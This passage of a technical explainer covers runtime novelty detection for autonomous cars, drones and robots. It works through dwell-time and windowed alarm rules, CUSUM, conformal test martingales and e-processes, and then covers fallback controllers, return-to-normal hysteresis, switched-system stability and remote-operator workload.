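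### Several flags in a row

The simplest rule counts consecutive flags. With $p_t$ as the conformal p-value of reading $t$ and $\alpha$ as the flag threshold, the counter is

$$c_t = \begin{cases} c_{t-1}+1 & \text{if } p_t \le \alpha,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

and the check raises an alarm when $c_t$ reaches $k$.

If the readings were independent, $k=3$ would be plenty. At 20 readings a second and a 1% flag rate, three flags in a row would occur $72{,}000 \times 0.01^3 \approx 0.07$ times an hour, or about once every 14 hours.

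But flags come in bunches. Suppose that 1% of covered readings are still flags, and that each flag is followed by another with probability 0.9. The average run then has 10 flags, so the 720 flags an hour form 72 runs. A run reaches three flags with probability $0.9^2 = 0.81$, which gives about 58 false alarms an hour. In general the number is $72 \times 0.9^{k-1}$:

| Flags in a row | Dwell time | Distance at 97 km/h | False alarms an hour |
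| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.15 s | 4 m | 58 |
| 10 | 0.5 s | 13 m | 28 |
| 20 | 1.0 s | 27 m | 10 |
| 42 | 2.1 s | 56 m | 0.96 |

So getting below one false alarm an hour takes 42 readings instead of three. The 0.9 is an invented value, and engineers have to estimate the real one from recordings of covered drives with the frames in their original order. Very long runs may also be more common in practice than in this model, since a smear on the lens can last for hours.

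A long run is hard to complete even when the context really is uncovered. If the check flags a share $d$ of the uncovered readings, independently of one another, the average wait for $k$ flags in a row is

$$\frac{d^{-k}-1}{1-d}$$

readings. With $d = 90\%$ that is 3.7 readings for $k=3$, but 825 readings, or 41 seconds, for $k=42$. Misses probably come in bunches too, which would shorten the wait, but I would not want to rely on that in a car.

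### Counting flags in a window

An m-out-of-n rule tolerates some misses. It raises an alarm when at least $m$ of the last $n$ readings are flags:

$$\sum_{i=t-n+1}^{t} \mathbf{1}[p_i \le \alpha] \;\ge\; m .$$

With $d = 90\%$ and independent misses, a window of 42 uncovered readings has all 42 flagged only 1.2% of the time, but at least 34 flagged 98% of the time. Lowering $m$ shortens the delay but lets more false alarms through.

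Sateesan and Dushku (2026), in *TERMon*, use short windows in a hardware monitor for image classifiers, which flags an output when simple statistics of the network leave their usual ranges. Their prototype needs two flags out of three. If each reading is a flag with probability $q$, independently of the others, a window meets this rule with probability

$$3q^2(1-q)+q^3 .$$

At their measured false-flag rate of 1.03%, the chance that at least two of three readings are falsely flagged is 0.00032, or about 23 such windows an hour at 20 readings a second. They calculate that requiring four flags out of six would give one false alarm in 9.2 million readings, or 128 hours at that speed. The four-out-of-six rule is slower to detect real faults, however. When corrupted weights caused flags on 66.5% of readings, it would raise an alarm within twelve readings 93.6% of the time, compared with at least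 99% for two out of three.

All of these figures are based on the assumption that flags are independent, and Sateesan and Dushku say that choosing a rule for deployment requires tests on ordered recordings. For example, the braking car's flags came in bunches, and runs of four or more would alone trigger the four-out-of-six rule about 52 times an hour.

Combining readings over a window can compensate for a weak score, though. The monitor flagged only 13.6% of images from an unfamiliar collection. If such images kept coming and the flags were independent, a rule requiring two flags in three consecutive readings would still raise an alarm after 36 readings on average.

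Counting flags ignores how high each score was. A moving average of the scores $a_t$ keeps that information:

$$\bar a_t = \bar a_{t-1} + \frac{a_t - a_{t-n}}{n}.$$

A moving average has two parameters, the window length $n$ and the alarm level. A longer window smooths out more noise but responds more slowly. If the alarm level is halfway between the average scores for familiar and novel contexts, a sudden change takes about $n/2$ readings to detect. A single very large score can also raise the average, so engineers may want to cap scores before averaging them.

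### Cumulative sums

The cumulative sum rule, or CUSUM, has no fixed window. It keeps a running total

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - \delta)$$

and raises an alarm when $S_t$ exceeds a level $h$. Here $x_t$ measures the novelty of the reading, and the allowance $\delta$ lies between the average of $x_t$ in covered contexts and its average in uncovered ones. In covered driving the total therefore keeps falling back to zero.

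One choice is $x_t = -\ln p_t$, which averages 1 when the p-values are uniform between 0 and 1. With $\delta = 2$ and $h = 20$, a p-value of 0.01 adds $4.6 - 2 = 2.6$ to the total, so eight such readings in a row raise an alarm after 0.4 seconds. With p-values of 0.05, it takes 21 readings. A road sign that produces p-values of 0.05 for a quarter of a second raises the total to about 5, and the total then falls back to zero.

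Raising the threshold $h$ is worthwhile when readings are independent, because the interval between false alarms grows exponentially with $h$ while the detection delay grows only linearly. In this example, raising $h$ by 1 multiplies the average interval by about 2.2 and adds 0.4 readings to the delay at a p-value of 0.01. Raising $h$ helps less when readings are correlated, because a single odd billboard adds to the total in frame after frame.

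### Betting on small p-values

A conformal test martingale measures evidence as the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets, before every reading, that the next p-value will be small. The power martingale updates the wealth by

$$M_t = M_{t-1}\cdot \varepsilon\, p_t^{\,\varepsilon-1}, \qquad 0<\varepsilon<1 .$$

The betting exponent $\varepsilon$ is unrelated to the flag threshold $\alpha$, although Cai and Koutsoukos use the same letter for both. An exponent near 1 makes the bet cautious. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the wealth by 5, a p-value of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and a p-value of 1 halves it.

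The bet is fair because $\int_0^1 \varepsilon p^{\varepsilon-1}\,dp = 1$. If the p-values are independent and uniform, the expected wealth stays at 1. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the wealth ever reaches a level $C$ is then at most $1/C$, however long the check runs. Setting the alarm at $C = 20$ therefore keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm to at most 5%.

A p-value of zero makes the wealth infinite from then on, whatever the later readings, because $\varepsilon - 1$ is negative and $0^{\varepsilon-1}$ is therefore infinite. Cai and Koutsoukos's p-values can be zero because their formula omits the "plus one". If it were included, the wealth could grow at most 22.6-fold in one step with their 2,040 calibration images and $\varepsilon = 0.5$.

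The choice of $\varepsilon$ matters, and the mixture martingale avoids it by averaging over all exponents:

$$M_t = \int_0^1 \prod_{i=1}^{t} \varepsilon\, p_i^{\,\varepsilon-1}\, d\varepsilon .$$

A more practical weakness of plain martingales is that the gambler loses money during covered driving. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and uniform p-values, the logarithm of the wealth falls by 0.19 per reading on average. After one minute of covered driving, a storm with p-values of 0.01 would have to last 146 readings, or 7.3 seconds, to bring the wealth up to 20. After an hour, it would have to last more than seven minutes.

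Engineers can reset the wealth to 1 whenever it falls below 1, which makes its logarithm a CUSUM statistic. Ville's guarantee then no longer holds, and a false alarm will eventually occur. If the readings are independent, however, false alarms are still at least $C$ readings apart on average, where $C$ is the alarm threshold. Setting $C = 72{,}000$ makes the average interval at least an hour, and seven readings in a row with p-values of 0.01 are enough to raise the alarm.

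### Two hundred approaches in the rain

Cai and Koutsoukos tested two such rules on the braking car in 2020. In each of 200 simulated approaches, the precipitation setting started between 0 and 10, began to rise after 10 to 30 frames by 0.1 to 0.5 per frame, and levelled off after 90 to 110 frames. It stayed below 20, the limit of the training data, in 108 runs and went above it in 92. Each run ended at the first alarm, and they measured the delay as the number of frames between the setting passing 20 and the alarm.

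The VAE detector makes $N$ reconstructions of each image and computes a p-value for each reconstruction. It combines these p-values in a mixture martingale and feeds the martingale's logarithm to a CUSUM. The deep SVDD detector computes one p-value per image. It computes the mixture martingale over the last $N$ images and compares its logarithm directly with $h$.

| Detector | $N$ | $\delta$ | $h$ | False alarms in 108 runs | Average delay |
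| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VAE | 5 | 5 | 42 | 2 | 17.91 frames (0.90 s) |
| VAE | 5 | 5 | 49 | 0 | 19.84 frames (0.99 s) |
| VAE | 10 | 6 | 156 | 0 | 18.65 frames (0.93 s) |
| VAE | 10 | 10 | 106 | 0 | 19.30 frames (0.97 s) |
| VAE | 20 | 16 | 250 | 2 | 17.63 frames (0.88 s) |
| VAE | 20 | 18 | 240 | 0 | 18.46 frames (0.92 s) |
| SVDD | 5 | none | 8 | 2 | 15.12 frames (0.76 s) |
| SVDD | 5 | none | 9 | 1 | 20.85 frames (1.04 s) |
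| SVDD | 10 | none | 12 | 1 | 14.38 frames (0.72 s) |
| SVDD | 10 | none | 14 | 0 | 17.78 frames (0.89 s) |
| SVDD | 20 | none | 16 | 1 | 12.02 frames (0.60 s) |
| SVDD | 20 | none | 17 | 0 | 13.29 frames (0.66 s) |

Like the VAE detector, the SVDD detector missed none of the 92 runs. In all but one setting the average delay was under a second. These delays are less serious than they look because the rain increased gradually. Eighteen frames after passing 20, the rain setting had reached only about 22 to 29, where the distance estimates may still have been usable. The false-alarm counts are weaker evidence than they seem, because 108 runs of about seven seconds amount to less than 13 minutes of driving in covered conditions. A check with two false alarms an hour would probably have produced none in that time.

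The speed-limit sign mentioned earlier disturbed the VAE detector more than the SVDD detector. In 2020 Cai and Koutsoukos attributed this to the SVDD detector's sliding window. In the journal version, *Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components* (2022), they instead attribute it to the fact that the SVDD detector doesn't have to reconstruct the sign. Both explanations may be true.

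They chose $\delta$ and $h$ by a simple search for settings with an average delay below 25 frames, and the journal version adds a limit on false alarms. They describe no separate runs for this search, so the results in the table are probably somewhat optimistic. The alarm levels come from trial and error on rain rather than from Ville's inequality, so an engineer who expects fog would have to search again.

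The journal version adds a test on real recordings from a Ford research vehicle, using a network that predicts changes in heading. Training used one cloudy drive on freeways, overpasses and bridges, and the uncovered runs came from sunny residential streets. Across the settings, the two detectors raised no false alarms in 50 covered runs and missed at most one of 50 uncovered ones. Average delays were 10 to 14 frames, fewer than in the simulator, but the camera took only seven images a second, so these delays lasted 1.4 to 1.9 seconds. The test was also fairly easy because weather and road type changed together.

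### Ten reconstructions of one image

The VAE detector treats $N$ reconstructions as $N$ pieces of evidence. In 2020 Cai and Koutsoukos argued that the p-values of these reconstructions are independent and uniform, as the martingale requires. They withdrew this claim in the journal version because all the reconstructions depend on the same input image.

Suppose a covered image happens to reconstruct badly, and all ten of its reconstructions have a p-value of 0.01. Without the correction, the gambler counts them separately, which with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ multiplies the wealth by $5^{10}$, or almost 10 million. Counting them as one observation multiplies it by only 5. About one covered image in a hundred is this unusual, so the car would meet hundreds of them an hour. Repeated sampling makes the image's score steadier by averaging out the VAE's randomness, but it provides no new information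 about the road.

The CUSUM's high alarm level compensates for the inflated evidence. With $N=10$, $\delta=6$ and $h=156$, and assuming a natural logarithm, the detector would raise an alarm after about 12 images if every reconstruction had a p-value of 0.01. So it works as a dwell rule of roughly half a second, and engineers should judge it by its measured false alarms.

The SVDD detector has a milder version of the same problem, because neighbouring frames look alike. The journal version bases the window length on the average correlation between scores at different time lags, which falls below 0.1 beyond nine frames. This average can be low even when consecutive frames are strongly correlated.

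Extra reconstructions also take time. On a desktop computer with a large graphics card in 2020, the VAE detector took 19, 37 and 75 milliseconds per image with 5, 10 and 20 reconstructions, while the SVDD detector took about 2. A new image arrives every 50 milliseconds, so with 20 reconstructions the VAE detector would fall 3.5 seconds behind over 140 images. If it skipped images instead, it would score about 13 a second, and its average delay of 18.46 frames would become 1.4 seconds. The journal version reports slightly faster times, but 20 reconstructions still take about 65 milliseconds, which is longer than the interval between images.

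### Guarantees that hold at any time

Several monitors from 2026 are designed to keep Ville's guarantee without reacting slowly after a long quiet stretch. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) divides the gambler's starting money among bettors, one for each possible starting time. Each bettor holds its share as cash until it starts, so it loses nothing beforehand. The shares add up to 1 and shrink slowly, roughly as $1/(s \ln^2 s)$ for a start at reading $s$. A bettor that starts after an hour of driving receives about one thirteen-millionth of the money, but this handicap is tiny compared with the losses of a gambler who has been betting for the whole hour.

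Newer conformal martingales compare every reading with a fixed calibration set. Older ones rank each reading among all earlier ones, so a long storm gradually comes to look normal. Because the calibration set may be unrepresentative, the payoff of each bet is reduced by an amount that depends on the possible error in the ranks. With 2,040 independent calibration scores and 95% confidence, that error is about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average rank must therefore differ from one half by more than about 0.03 before the bets become profitable.

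In a test with artificial scores whose average jumped by one standard deviation, an earlier method with the same charge had a median delay of 24 readings if the jump came at once and 216 if it came after 4,000 readings. The new method's delay grew by only 2 to 4 readings each time the time before the jump became 2.7 times longer. In a test on photographs with artificial corruption, the two methods had median delays of 51 and 245 readings after 8,000 clean images. Liu and colleagues also prove that for any monitor that limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, the delay must grow roughly with the logarithm of the time before the change. A CUSUM avoids this growth only because it allows repeated false alarms.

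The memory requirement is a drawback for a car because it grows with the square of the number of readings, and an hour produces 72,000 of them. Restarting the monitor for every trip would help, but the guarantee would then apply to each trip separately, so a 5% limit would allow a false alarm in one trip out of 20 on average.

*Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) handles the fixed calibration set without a penalty. If the first new readings rank surprisingly high, the calibration scores are probably a little low, so the next reading will tend to rank high too. The paper derives the exact distribution of the next rank given the earlier ones, and the gambler bets against that distribution instead of the uniform one.

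Neither method accounts for the similarity between consecutive video frames. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) notes more generally that a monitor's scores can inherit dependence over time from the system it watches, which breaks exchangeability even if nothing has changed. Another approach is to test a statement about the next reading given everything observed so far. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) tests a model's predictions of the next state this way, without assuming exchangeability or constant conditions.

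The general tool is the e-process, a non-negative running total whose expected value is at most 1 whenever one stops, provided the tested statement is true. Martingales with fair bets are a special case. For the braking car, engineers might test the statement "after a flag, the probability of another flag is at most 0.9". The largest safe bet then multiplies the wealth by $1/0.9 \approx 1.11$ with each further flag and loses everything if no flag follows. Because the tested statement allows flags to bunch, each further flag is weak evidence, and the wealth takes 29 of them, or about 1.5 seconds, to grow from 1 to 20.

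Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, applied an e-process to a robot arm. They monitor a learned function $B$ of the arm's state $x_t$ that should not rise on average while the arm is safe. The update is

$$M_{t+1} = M_t\,\big(1+\lambda_t\,[B(x_{t+1})-B(x_t)]\big), \qquad 0\le\lambda_t\le \frac{1}{B(x_t)},$$

where the bet $\lambda_t$ depends only on earlier states. The alarm level is $C\,a^{K-t}$ for a task of at most $K$ steps. A patience parameter $a$ above 1 demands stronger evidence early on. A value below 1 permits earlier alarms but weakens the guarantee.

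In 180 runs with faults such as rotated commands or a constant push, the arm left its permitted workspace 83 times without the monitor. Stopping the arm when an alarm was raised reduced this to 19 times with an impatient setting, 40 with $a=1$ and 65 with a patient setting. The impatient setting raised the bound on false alarms from 10% to about 27% per run, although no fault-free run raised an alarm. In some of the remaining cases, the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had built up. Cao and colleagues test a condition on the arm's motion rather than the novelty of images, but a novelty check also needs time to build up evidence.

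### The longest permissible dwell time

False alarms set a minimum dwell time, and physics sets a maximum. Suppose a car travelling at speed $v$ enters an uncovered context when it has a distance $D$ left in which to stop, and that it brakes with deceleration $b$ after an alarm. Before it stands still, the following has to happen:

1. The readings begin to look novel, after a time $T_{\text{onset}}$.
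2. The camera delivers the next image, after $T_{\text{sense}}$.
3. The computer scores it, which takes $T_{\text{score}}$.
4. The evidence persists for the dwell time $T_{\text{dwell}}$.
5. The alarm reaches the brakes and they build up force, which takes $T_{\text{act}}$.
6. The car brakes over a distance of $v^2/(2b)$.

It travels at full speed through the first five steps, so the dwell time must satisfy

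$$T_{\text{dwell}} \;\le\; \frac{D - v^2/(2b)}{v} - T_{\text{onset}} - T_{\text{sense}} - T_{\text{score}} - T_{\text{act}} .$$

In one of the simulated runs, the car started 97.6 metres from the obstacle at 26.9 m/s (97 km/h). A 1-metre margin leaves $D = 96.6$ metres. This example assumes a sudden change ($T_{\text{onset}} = 0$), 0.05 seconds for the next image, 0.04 for scoring and 0.3 for the brakes to respond. On a dry road with $b = 7$ m/s², braking takes 52 metres, which leaves 1.28 seconds for the dwell time, enough for 25 readings.

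Real rain also makes the road slippery. With $b = 5$ m/s², braking takes 72 metres, which leaves 0.51 seconds, or 10 readings. If flags are bunched as before, requiring ten in a row would give 28 false alarms an hour. Getting below one an hour would require 42 readings, which would take four times as long as the car has. The car could approach more slowly, and at 75 km/h it would have just enough time for the 42 readings. Engineers could also look for a score that separates rain more clearly, or let weaker evidence trigger a milder response than full braking.

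Each time in the budget should be close to the worst case rather than the average. The VAE detector with ten reconstructions had an average delay of 0.93 seconds, so many runs took longer.

### When the computer is slow

*Embedded Out-of-Distribution Detection on an Autonomous Robot Platform* (Yuhas, Feng and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which timing caused all the collisions. A small wheeled robot drove towards an obstacle 70 centimetres away while a β-VAE scored images for novelty on the robot's Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. The training images showed only clear lanes, so the obstacle counted as novel. The robot had no dwell time, so it stopped at the first image that scored higher than 80% of familiar ones. That threshold would flag one familiar image in five.

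The machine stopped in time in 35 of 40 runs. In the other five, the camera captured an image that scored high enough before the collision, but the detector finished scoring it too late. The detector took a median of 0.54 seconds per image, and in all five failures its last two executions took longer, up to 1.3 seconds. Transmitting images and motor commands took little time by comparison. Yuhas and colleagues attribute the delays to an operating system that doesn't guarantee when a task will finish. At 0.54 seconds per image, requiring three flagged images in a row would have added about a second.

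A novelty check can also slow down the component it guards. In *Demo Abstract* (2022), a similar robot had to stop when confetti, used as artificial snow, fell in front of it. The check responded within 800 milliseconds and the lane-following program kept to its schedule, but the object detector slowed drastically because the processor was almost fully loaded and the memory was full. *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems* (2023) treats this as a design problem for the whole vehicle. On its test computer, the object detector and the novelty check had to take turns on one graphics processor, with a deadline every 250 milliseconds. Even without the check, the object detector overlooked objects when given small images and missed its deadlines when given large ones.

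Smaller images and lower-precision arithmetic can make a detector much faster. Yuhas, Ng and Easwaran (2022), in *Design Methodology for Deep Out-of-Distribution Detectors in Real-Time Cyber-Physical Systems*, searched automatically over image size, colour and resizing method, then tried storing the network's numbers with fewer bits. They cut the response time of a β-VAE detector by 37.5% with a 3.5% loss of AUROC, and that of an optical-flow detector by 51.2% with a 0.7% loss. The search has to include every kind of novelty that matters. With colour images shrunk to 26 by 26 pixels, the β-VAE had an AUROC of 82% for changes in brightness but only 50% for rain.

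Moving a check to slower hardware lengthens its dwell time if the rule counts readings. Yuhas and colleagues chose a martingale window of 20 readings to cover one second at 20 images a second. Their unoptimised optical-flow detector processed only about eight images a second on a Raspberry Pi's main processor, where the same window would cover 2.5 seconds.

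## Responding to an alarm and returning to normal operation

Once the novelty check raises an alarm, the braking car can no longer rely on its distance estimates, so a different controller has to take over. Control engineers usually give the machine two controllers and a switch between them. The advanced controller does the normal driving and may contain learned parts that nobody can fully verify. The trusted controller is simple enough to analyse completely but performs worse, for example by braking earlier than necessary. This design is called the Simplex architecture, and the broader term in aviation is run-time assurance.

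The safety argument then depends mostly on the trusted controller and the switch. A classic Simplex switch monitors the plant's state and hands control to the trusted controller before the plant leaves the region where that controller can still keep it safe. In the braking car, that state includes the distance to the obstacle, which comes from the component in doubt, so the novelty check acts as a second trigger. Bloomfield and colleagues' safety-argument templates give a monitor separate guards for the environment, the system's health and its behaviour. A novelty check fits the environmental guard best and doesn't replace the other two.

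The car's trusted controller could take the distance $D$ from a radar and brake fully whenever

$$D \le \frac{v^2}{2b} + vT + m,$$

where $v$ is the speed, $b$ the deceleration on a wet road, $T$ the reaction time and $m$ a margin. Engineers can check a rule like this by hand. It would be an unpleasant way to drive every day, since radar sometimes mistakes a metal sign for an obstacle.

### Choosing a response

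| Response | What it relies on | Where it can go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slow down | Brakes, and attentive traffic behind | A fast motorway |
| Use other sensors | A sensor that the new conditions don't disturb | Fog that affects both camera and lidar |
| Hold position | Energy, and a way to stay in place | A drone in wind that has lost its position |
| Stop | A place where standing still is safe | A live lane, a level crossing |
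| Abort the manoeuvre | Room and power to leave | The last seconds of a landing |
| Ask a person | A connection and a free operator | Many machines asking at once |

Stopping can be hazardous for a robot that is balancing, carrying a load or in physical contact with someone, as *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) notes. For cars, the law scholar Bryant Walker Smith distinguishes pausing from reaching a "minimal risk condition", a term from the industry's standard on driving automation. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he writes that a car that pauses in an active lane, in a way no human driver would, arguably belongs in level 3 (a person must be ready to take over) rather than level 4 (the car handles its own fallback).

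A mild response can begin on weaker evidence because it does less harm if it is unnecessary. The car might slow down a little after a few flags, switch to radar at the alarm, and pull over only if the alarm continues.

### A fallback that works in the same conditions

The trusted controller has to work in whatever conditions caused the alarm. A backup network trained on the same light-rain images as the main component would probably fail in the same storm. Engineers therefore need to test the trusted controller in the cells of the context table where the main component has no data.

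Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, make this requirement precise. (MPC, or model predictive control, means planning several steps ahead, taking one step and planning again.) They assume that some measurements $y = g(x)$ of the state $x$ stay accurate whatever happens to the learned perception. In their example, a drone keeps its orientation and velocity but loses its position. A recovery set $\mathcal{X}_R$ is a set of safe states with a recovery policy $\pi_R$ such that

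$$f\big(x,\, \pi_R(g(x)),\, w\big) \in \mathcal{X}_R \quad \text{for all } x \in \mathcal{X}_R \text{ and all } w \in \mathcal{W},$$

where $f$ gives the next state and $\mathcal{W}$ contains the possible disturbances, such as gusts of wind. Once the machine is inside the set, it can stay there using only the reliable measurements. A drone that has landed in a field with its motors off meets the condition without knowing where it is.

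### Keeping the fallback within reach

A safe field is no use to a drone that can't get to it. The planner prevents this by repeating the following steps:

1. It computes a normal plan, along with a fallback plan that reaches a recovery set within a fixed number of steps, despite wind and tolerable estimation errors.
2. It requires both plans to start with the same control input, and the drone carries out that input.
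3. If there is no alarm, it plans again from the new state.
4. If there is an alarm, the drone follows the rest of the fallback plan, which the planner computed while the position estimate was still good.

The planner never makes a normal move that leaves the drone without a fallback. In one simulation, a drone had to cross a road on which it must not land. It slowed down, stayed able to land on the near side, and crossed only after finding a plan that reached the far side. A drone that looked for a fallback only after its vision failed came down on the road. These simulations used a perfect monitor, so they test the planning but not the detection.

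An aircraft taxiing in a flight simulator provided the test with an imperfect monitor. Its network had learned from 40,000 images of clear mornings, and the fallback was to brake to a stop. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone recorded 100 runs in mixed weather and noted the novelty score at the first moment when the position or heading error exceeded a set tolerance. Calibrating on these scores limits missed failures, whereas the conformal thresholds described earlier limit only false flags:

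$$P(\text{missed failure}) \le \delta + \frac{1}{|A|+1}.$$

Here $|A|$ is the number of calibration runs in which the estimates failed, and engineers choose $\delta$. Getting the total to 5% requires at least 20 failed runs. The bound held in 900 further runs, with almost no unnecessary alarms at the 5% setting. With a 10% limit, no aircraft left the runway, and more than 80% of the runs that the fallback stopped would otherwise have ended in failure.

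The bound depends on examples of failure from the same mix of conditions, so it gives no assurance for untested weather. It also assumes that the alarm comes no later than the first intolerable error. A one-second alarm dwell time breaks that assumption unless the fallback plan also allows for a second of bad estimates.

### A fast detector and a slower judge

Many novel scenes are harmless, and braking for all of them would be a nuisance. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, use a fast detector to flag new observations and a large language model to assess whether they matter. The detector converts each observation into a feature vector and compares it with stored vectors from normal operation. It runs 20 times a second on a computer small enough for a robot, 357 times faster than sending a query to GPT-4.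 This implies that one GPT-4 answer takes up to about 18 seconds.

After an alarm, a vision-language model describes the scene in text, and a language model chooses between continuing and one of several recovery sets. For example, if burning debris covers a landing pad, the drone's vision may still locate the pad accurately, so checking the accuracy of the position estimate would not reveal the danger.

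The planner assumes the model will answer within $K$ time steps and keeps every recovery plan possible until then. At 20 steps a second, a two-second limit gives $K = 40$. With a slower model, the machine must keep more room in reserve, for instance by flying slower. The planner guarantees only that the recovery plans stay possible during the wait, so if the model wrongly classifies the debris as harmless, the drone will still land on it. If no answer arrives in time, the machine needs a default, which should be one of the recovery plans.

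Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues found that small models comparing feature vectors detected anomalies better than GPT-4 reasoning in words, so the fast stage is useful for its accuracy as well as its speed. Newer language models may judge better than GPT-4 did, but a vehicle still has to stay safe while it waits for their answer.

### When to return

The 2023 planner never returns to normal operation after an alarm. That is acceptable for an aircraft that has stopped on a taxiway, but a car would be of little use if it stayed in fallback for the rest of the day after one rain shower.

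If the car returned as soon as its novelty score dropped below the alarm threshold, a score hovering around that threshold would switch it back and forth. Engineers use several rules together to prevent this:

- The return threshold is lower than the alarm threshold, so there is a band of scores in which the car stays in its current mode. This is called hysteresis.
- The score has to stay below the return threshold for a return dwell time.
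- The car has to spend a minimum time in each mode.

A minimum stay in normal mode needs an exception for alarms, because it would otherwise suppress genuine ones. One solution is to allow the switch to fallback when an alarm occurs and make the next stay in fallback longer.

In this invented example, a car is travelling at 97 km/h. The alarm threshold is 8 with a dwell time of 1 second, and the return threshold is 5 with a dwell time of 10 seconds. The minimum stay is 30 seconds in fallback and 20 seconds in normal mode. If an alarm ends normal mode before the 20 seconds are up, the next fallback lasts at least 60 seconds.

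| Time | Score | Event | Mode afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12.0 s | 9 | A road sign raises the score for 0.3 s | Normal |
| 20.0 s | 3 | The car enters heavy rain | Normal |
| 20.4 s | 10 | The score passes 8 and the alarm dwell time starts | Normal |
| 21.4 s | 10 | Alarm | Fallback |
| 26.0 s | 4 | The car passes under a wide bridge and the return dwell time starts | Fallback |
| 29.0 s | 10 | The bridge ends and the return count goes back to zero | Fallback |
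| 35.0 s | 6.5 | The rain eases, but the score is between the thresholds | Fallback |
| 38.0 s | 4 | The return dwell time starts again | Fallback |
| 48.0 s | 4 | The return dwell time is over, but the minimum stay is not | Fallback |
| 51.4 s | 4 | The minimum stay ends | Normal |
| 55.0 s | 10 | A second cloudburst begins | Normal |
| 56.0 s | 10 | Alarm, with a minimum stay until 116.0 s | Fallback |

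The car switches three times. With a single threshold of 8 and no dwell times, it would have switched seven times by 55 seconds. Without the exception, the second alarm would have been delayed until 71.4 seconds, and the car would have driven another 415 metres in heavy rain using estimates that couldn't be trusted.

A low score is only indirect evidence that the learned component works again. The car can get better evidence by running the camera network in the background during the fallback and comparing its distance estimates with the radar's. If the two stay within half a metre of each other for ten seconds while the distance changes, that is stronger evidence than a low score. Waiting gives a parked car little further evidence, since every frame shows the same scene.

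### How switching can destabilise a stable machine

Frequent switching can do worse than annoy passengers. Suppose two errors, $u$ and $v$, describe how far a machine is from its target. In each time step controller A and controller B change them as follows:

$$A:\; (u,v) \to (0.5u + 2v,\; 0.5v), \qquad B:\; (u,v) \to (0.5u,\; 2u + 0.5v).$$

Either controller, left alone, brings both errors to zero. Alternating between them makes the errors grow:

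| Step | A only | A and B in turn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| 1 | (2.5, 0.5) | (2.5, 0.5) |
| 2 | (2.25, 0.25) | (1.25, 5.25) |
| 3 | (1.63, 0.13) | (11.13, 2.63) |
| 4 | (1.06, 0.06) | (5.56, 23.56) |

Controller A temporarily enlarges $u$ while it reduces $v$, and B does the reverse. Each takes over when the other has produced the error that it amplifies. If each controller runs for $m$ steps before the switch, a full cycle eventually multiplies the errors by about $(16m^2+2)/4^m$. This factor is 1.008 for $m=4$, so the errors still grow slowly, and 0.39 for $m=5$, so they die out.

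A fixed minimum stay of five steps would therefore be enough here. Hespanha and Morse (1999), in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, show that a machine can tolerate some quicker switches as long as switching is slow on average. Their condition limits the number of switches $N$ between any two times $\tau$ and $t$:

$$N(t,\tau) \le N_0 + \frac{t-\tau}{\tau_D}.$$

The average dwell time $\tau_D$ limits the long-run switching rate, and the "chatter bound" $N_0$ allows a few extra switches in a burst. For a suitable family of stable linear controllers, some finite $\tau_D$ guarantees stability for any chatter bound.

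The reason is easiest to see with an energy-like measure $V$ of the error. Between switches $V$ shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-2\lambda_0 t}$. Each controller has its own such measure, so a switch can raise the value by a factor of up to $\mu$. After $N$ switches,

$$V(t) \le \mu^{N} e^{-2\lambda_0 (t-\tau)}\, V(\tau) \le \mu^{N_0}\, e^{\left(\frac{\ln \mu}{\tau_D} - 2\lambda_0\right)(t-\tau)}\, V(\tau).$$

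The exponent is negative, and the error dies out, if

$$\tau_D > \frac{\ln \mu}{2\lambda_0}.$$

With $\mu = 10$ and $\lambda_0 = 0.2$ per second, the average dwell time has to exceed 5.8 seconds. In the rain sequence, the return at 51.4 seconds and the next alarm at 56.0 seconds are 4.6 seconds apart, which a fixed minimum of 5.8 seconds would forbid. The average condition allows this gap with $N_0 = 2$ because the car had spent 30 seconds in fallback beforehand. But $\mu^{N_0}$ is then 100, so with a quadratic $V$ the error can temporarily grow tenfold. The system is mathematically stable, but a car could leave its lane before the error shrinks.

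Hespanha and Morse also prove that a form of hysteresis can by itself keep switching slow enough. Their switch changes controller only when another controller's performance signal is better by a fixed proportion. The proof applies to signals with a particular mathematical form, so it doesn't cover two thresholds on a novelty score. Engineers should enforce the minimum time in each mode directly.

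The theorem has two further conditions that matter for a car. Every controller must be stable in the current environment, which is doubtful for a camera-based controller in heavy rain. All the controllers must also have the same target. If normal mode aims for 97 km/h and fallback for 75 km/h, repeated switching will make the car speed up and slow down indefinitely, even if both controllers are stable.

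### When a person has to answer

A person may recognise a situation that the machine can't, but needs time to look at it. At 97 km/h a car covers about 800 metres in 30 seconds, so it should already be slowing down or stopped somewhere safe when it requests help.

False alarms can quickly take up a lot of remote agents' time. In *Advice, not control*, Waymo (2026) states that about 70 remote agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. They answer requests and do not monitor the cars continuously. Suppose that all 3,000 cars are driving and each answer takes 30 seconds. One false alarm per car per hour would keep 25 agents busy. At 28 per car per hour, the rate calculated earlier for ten bunched flags in a row, 700 agents would be busy. Agents who almost always see harmless scenes may also start approving requests without looking properly.

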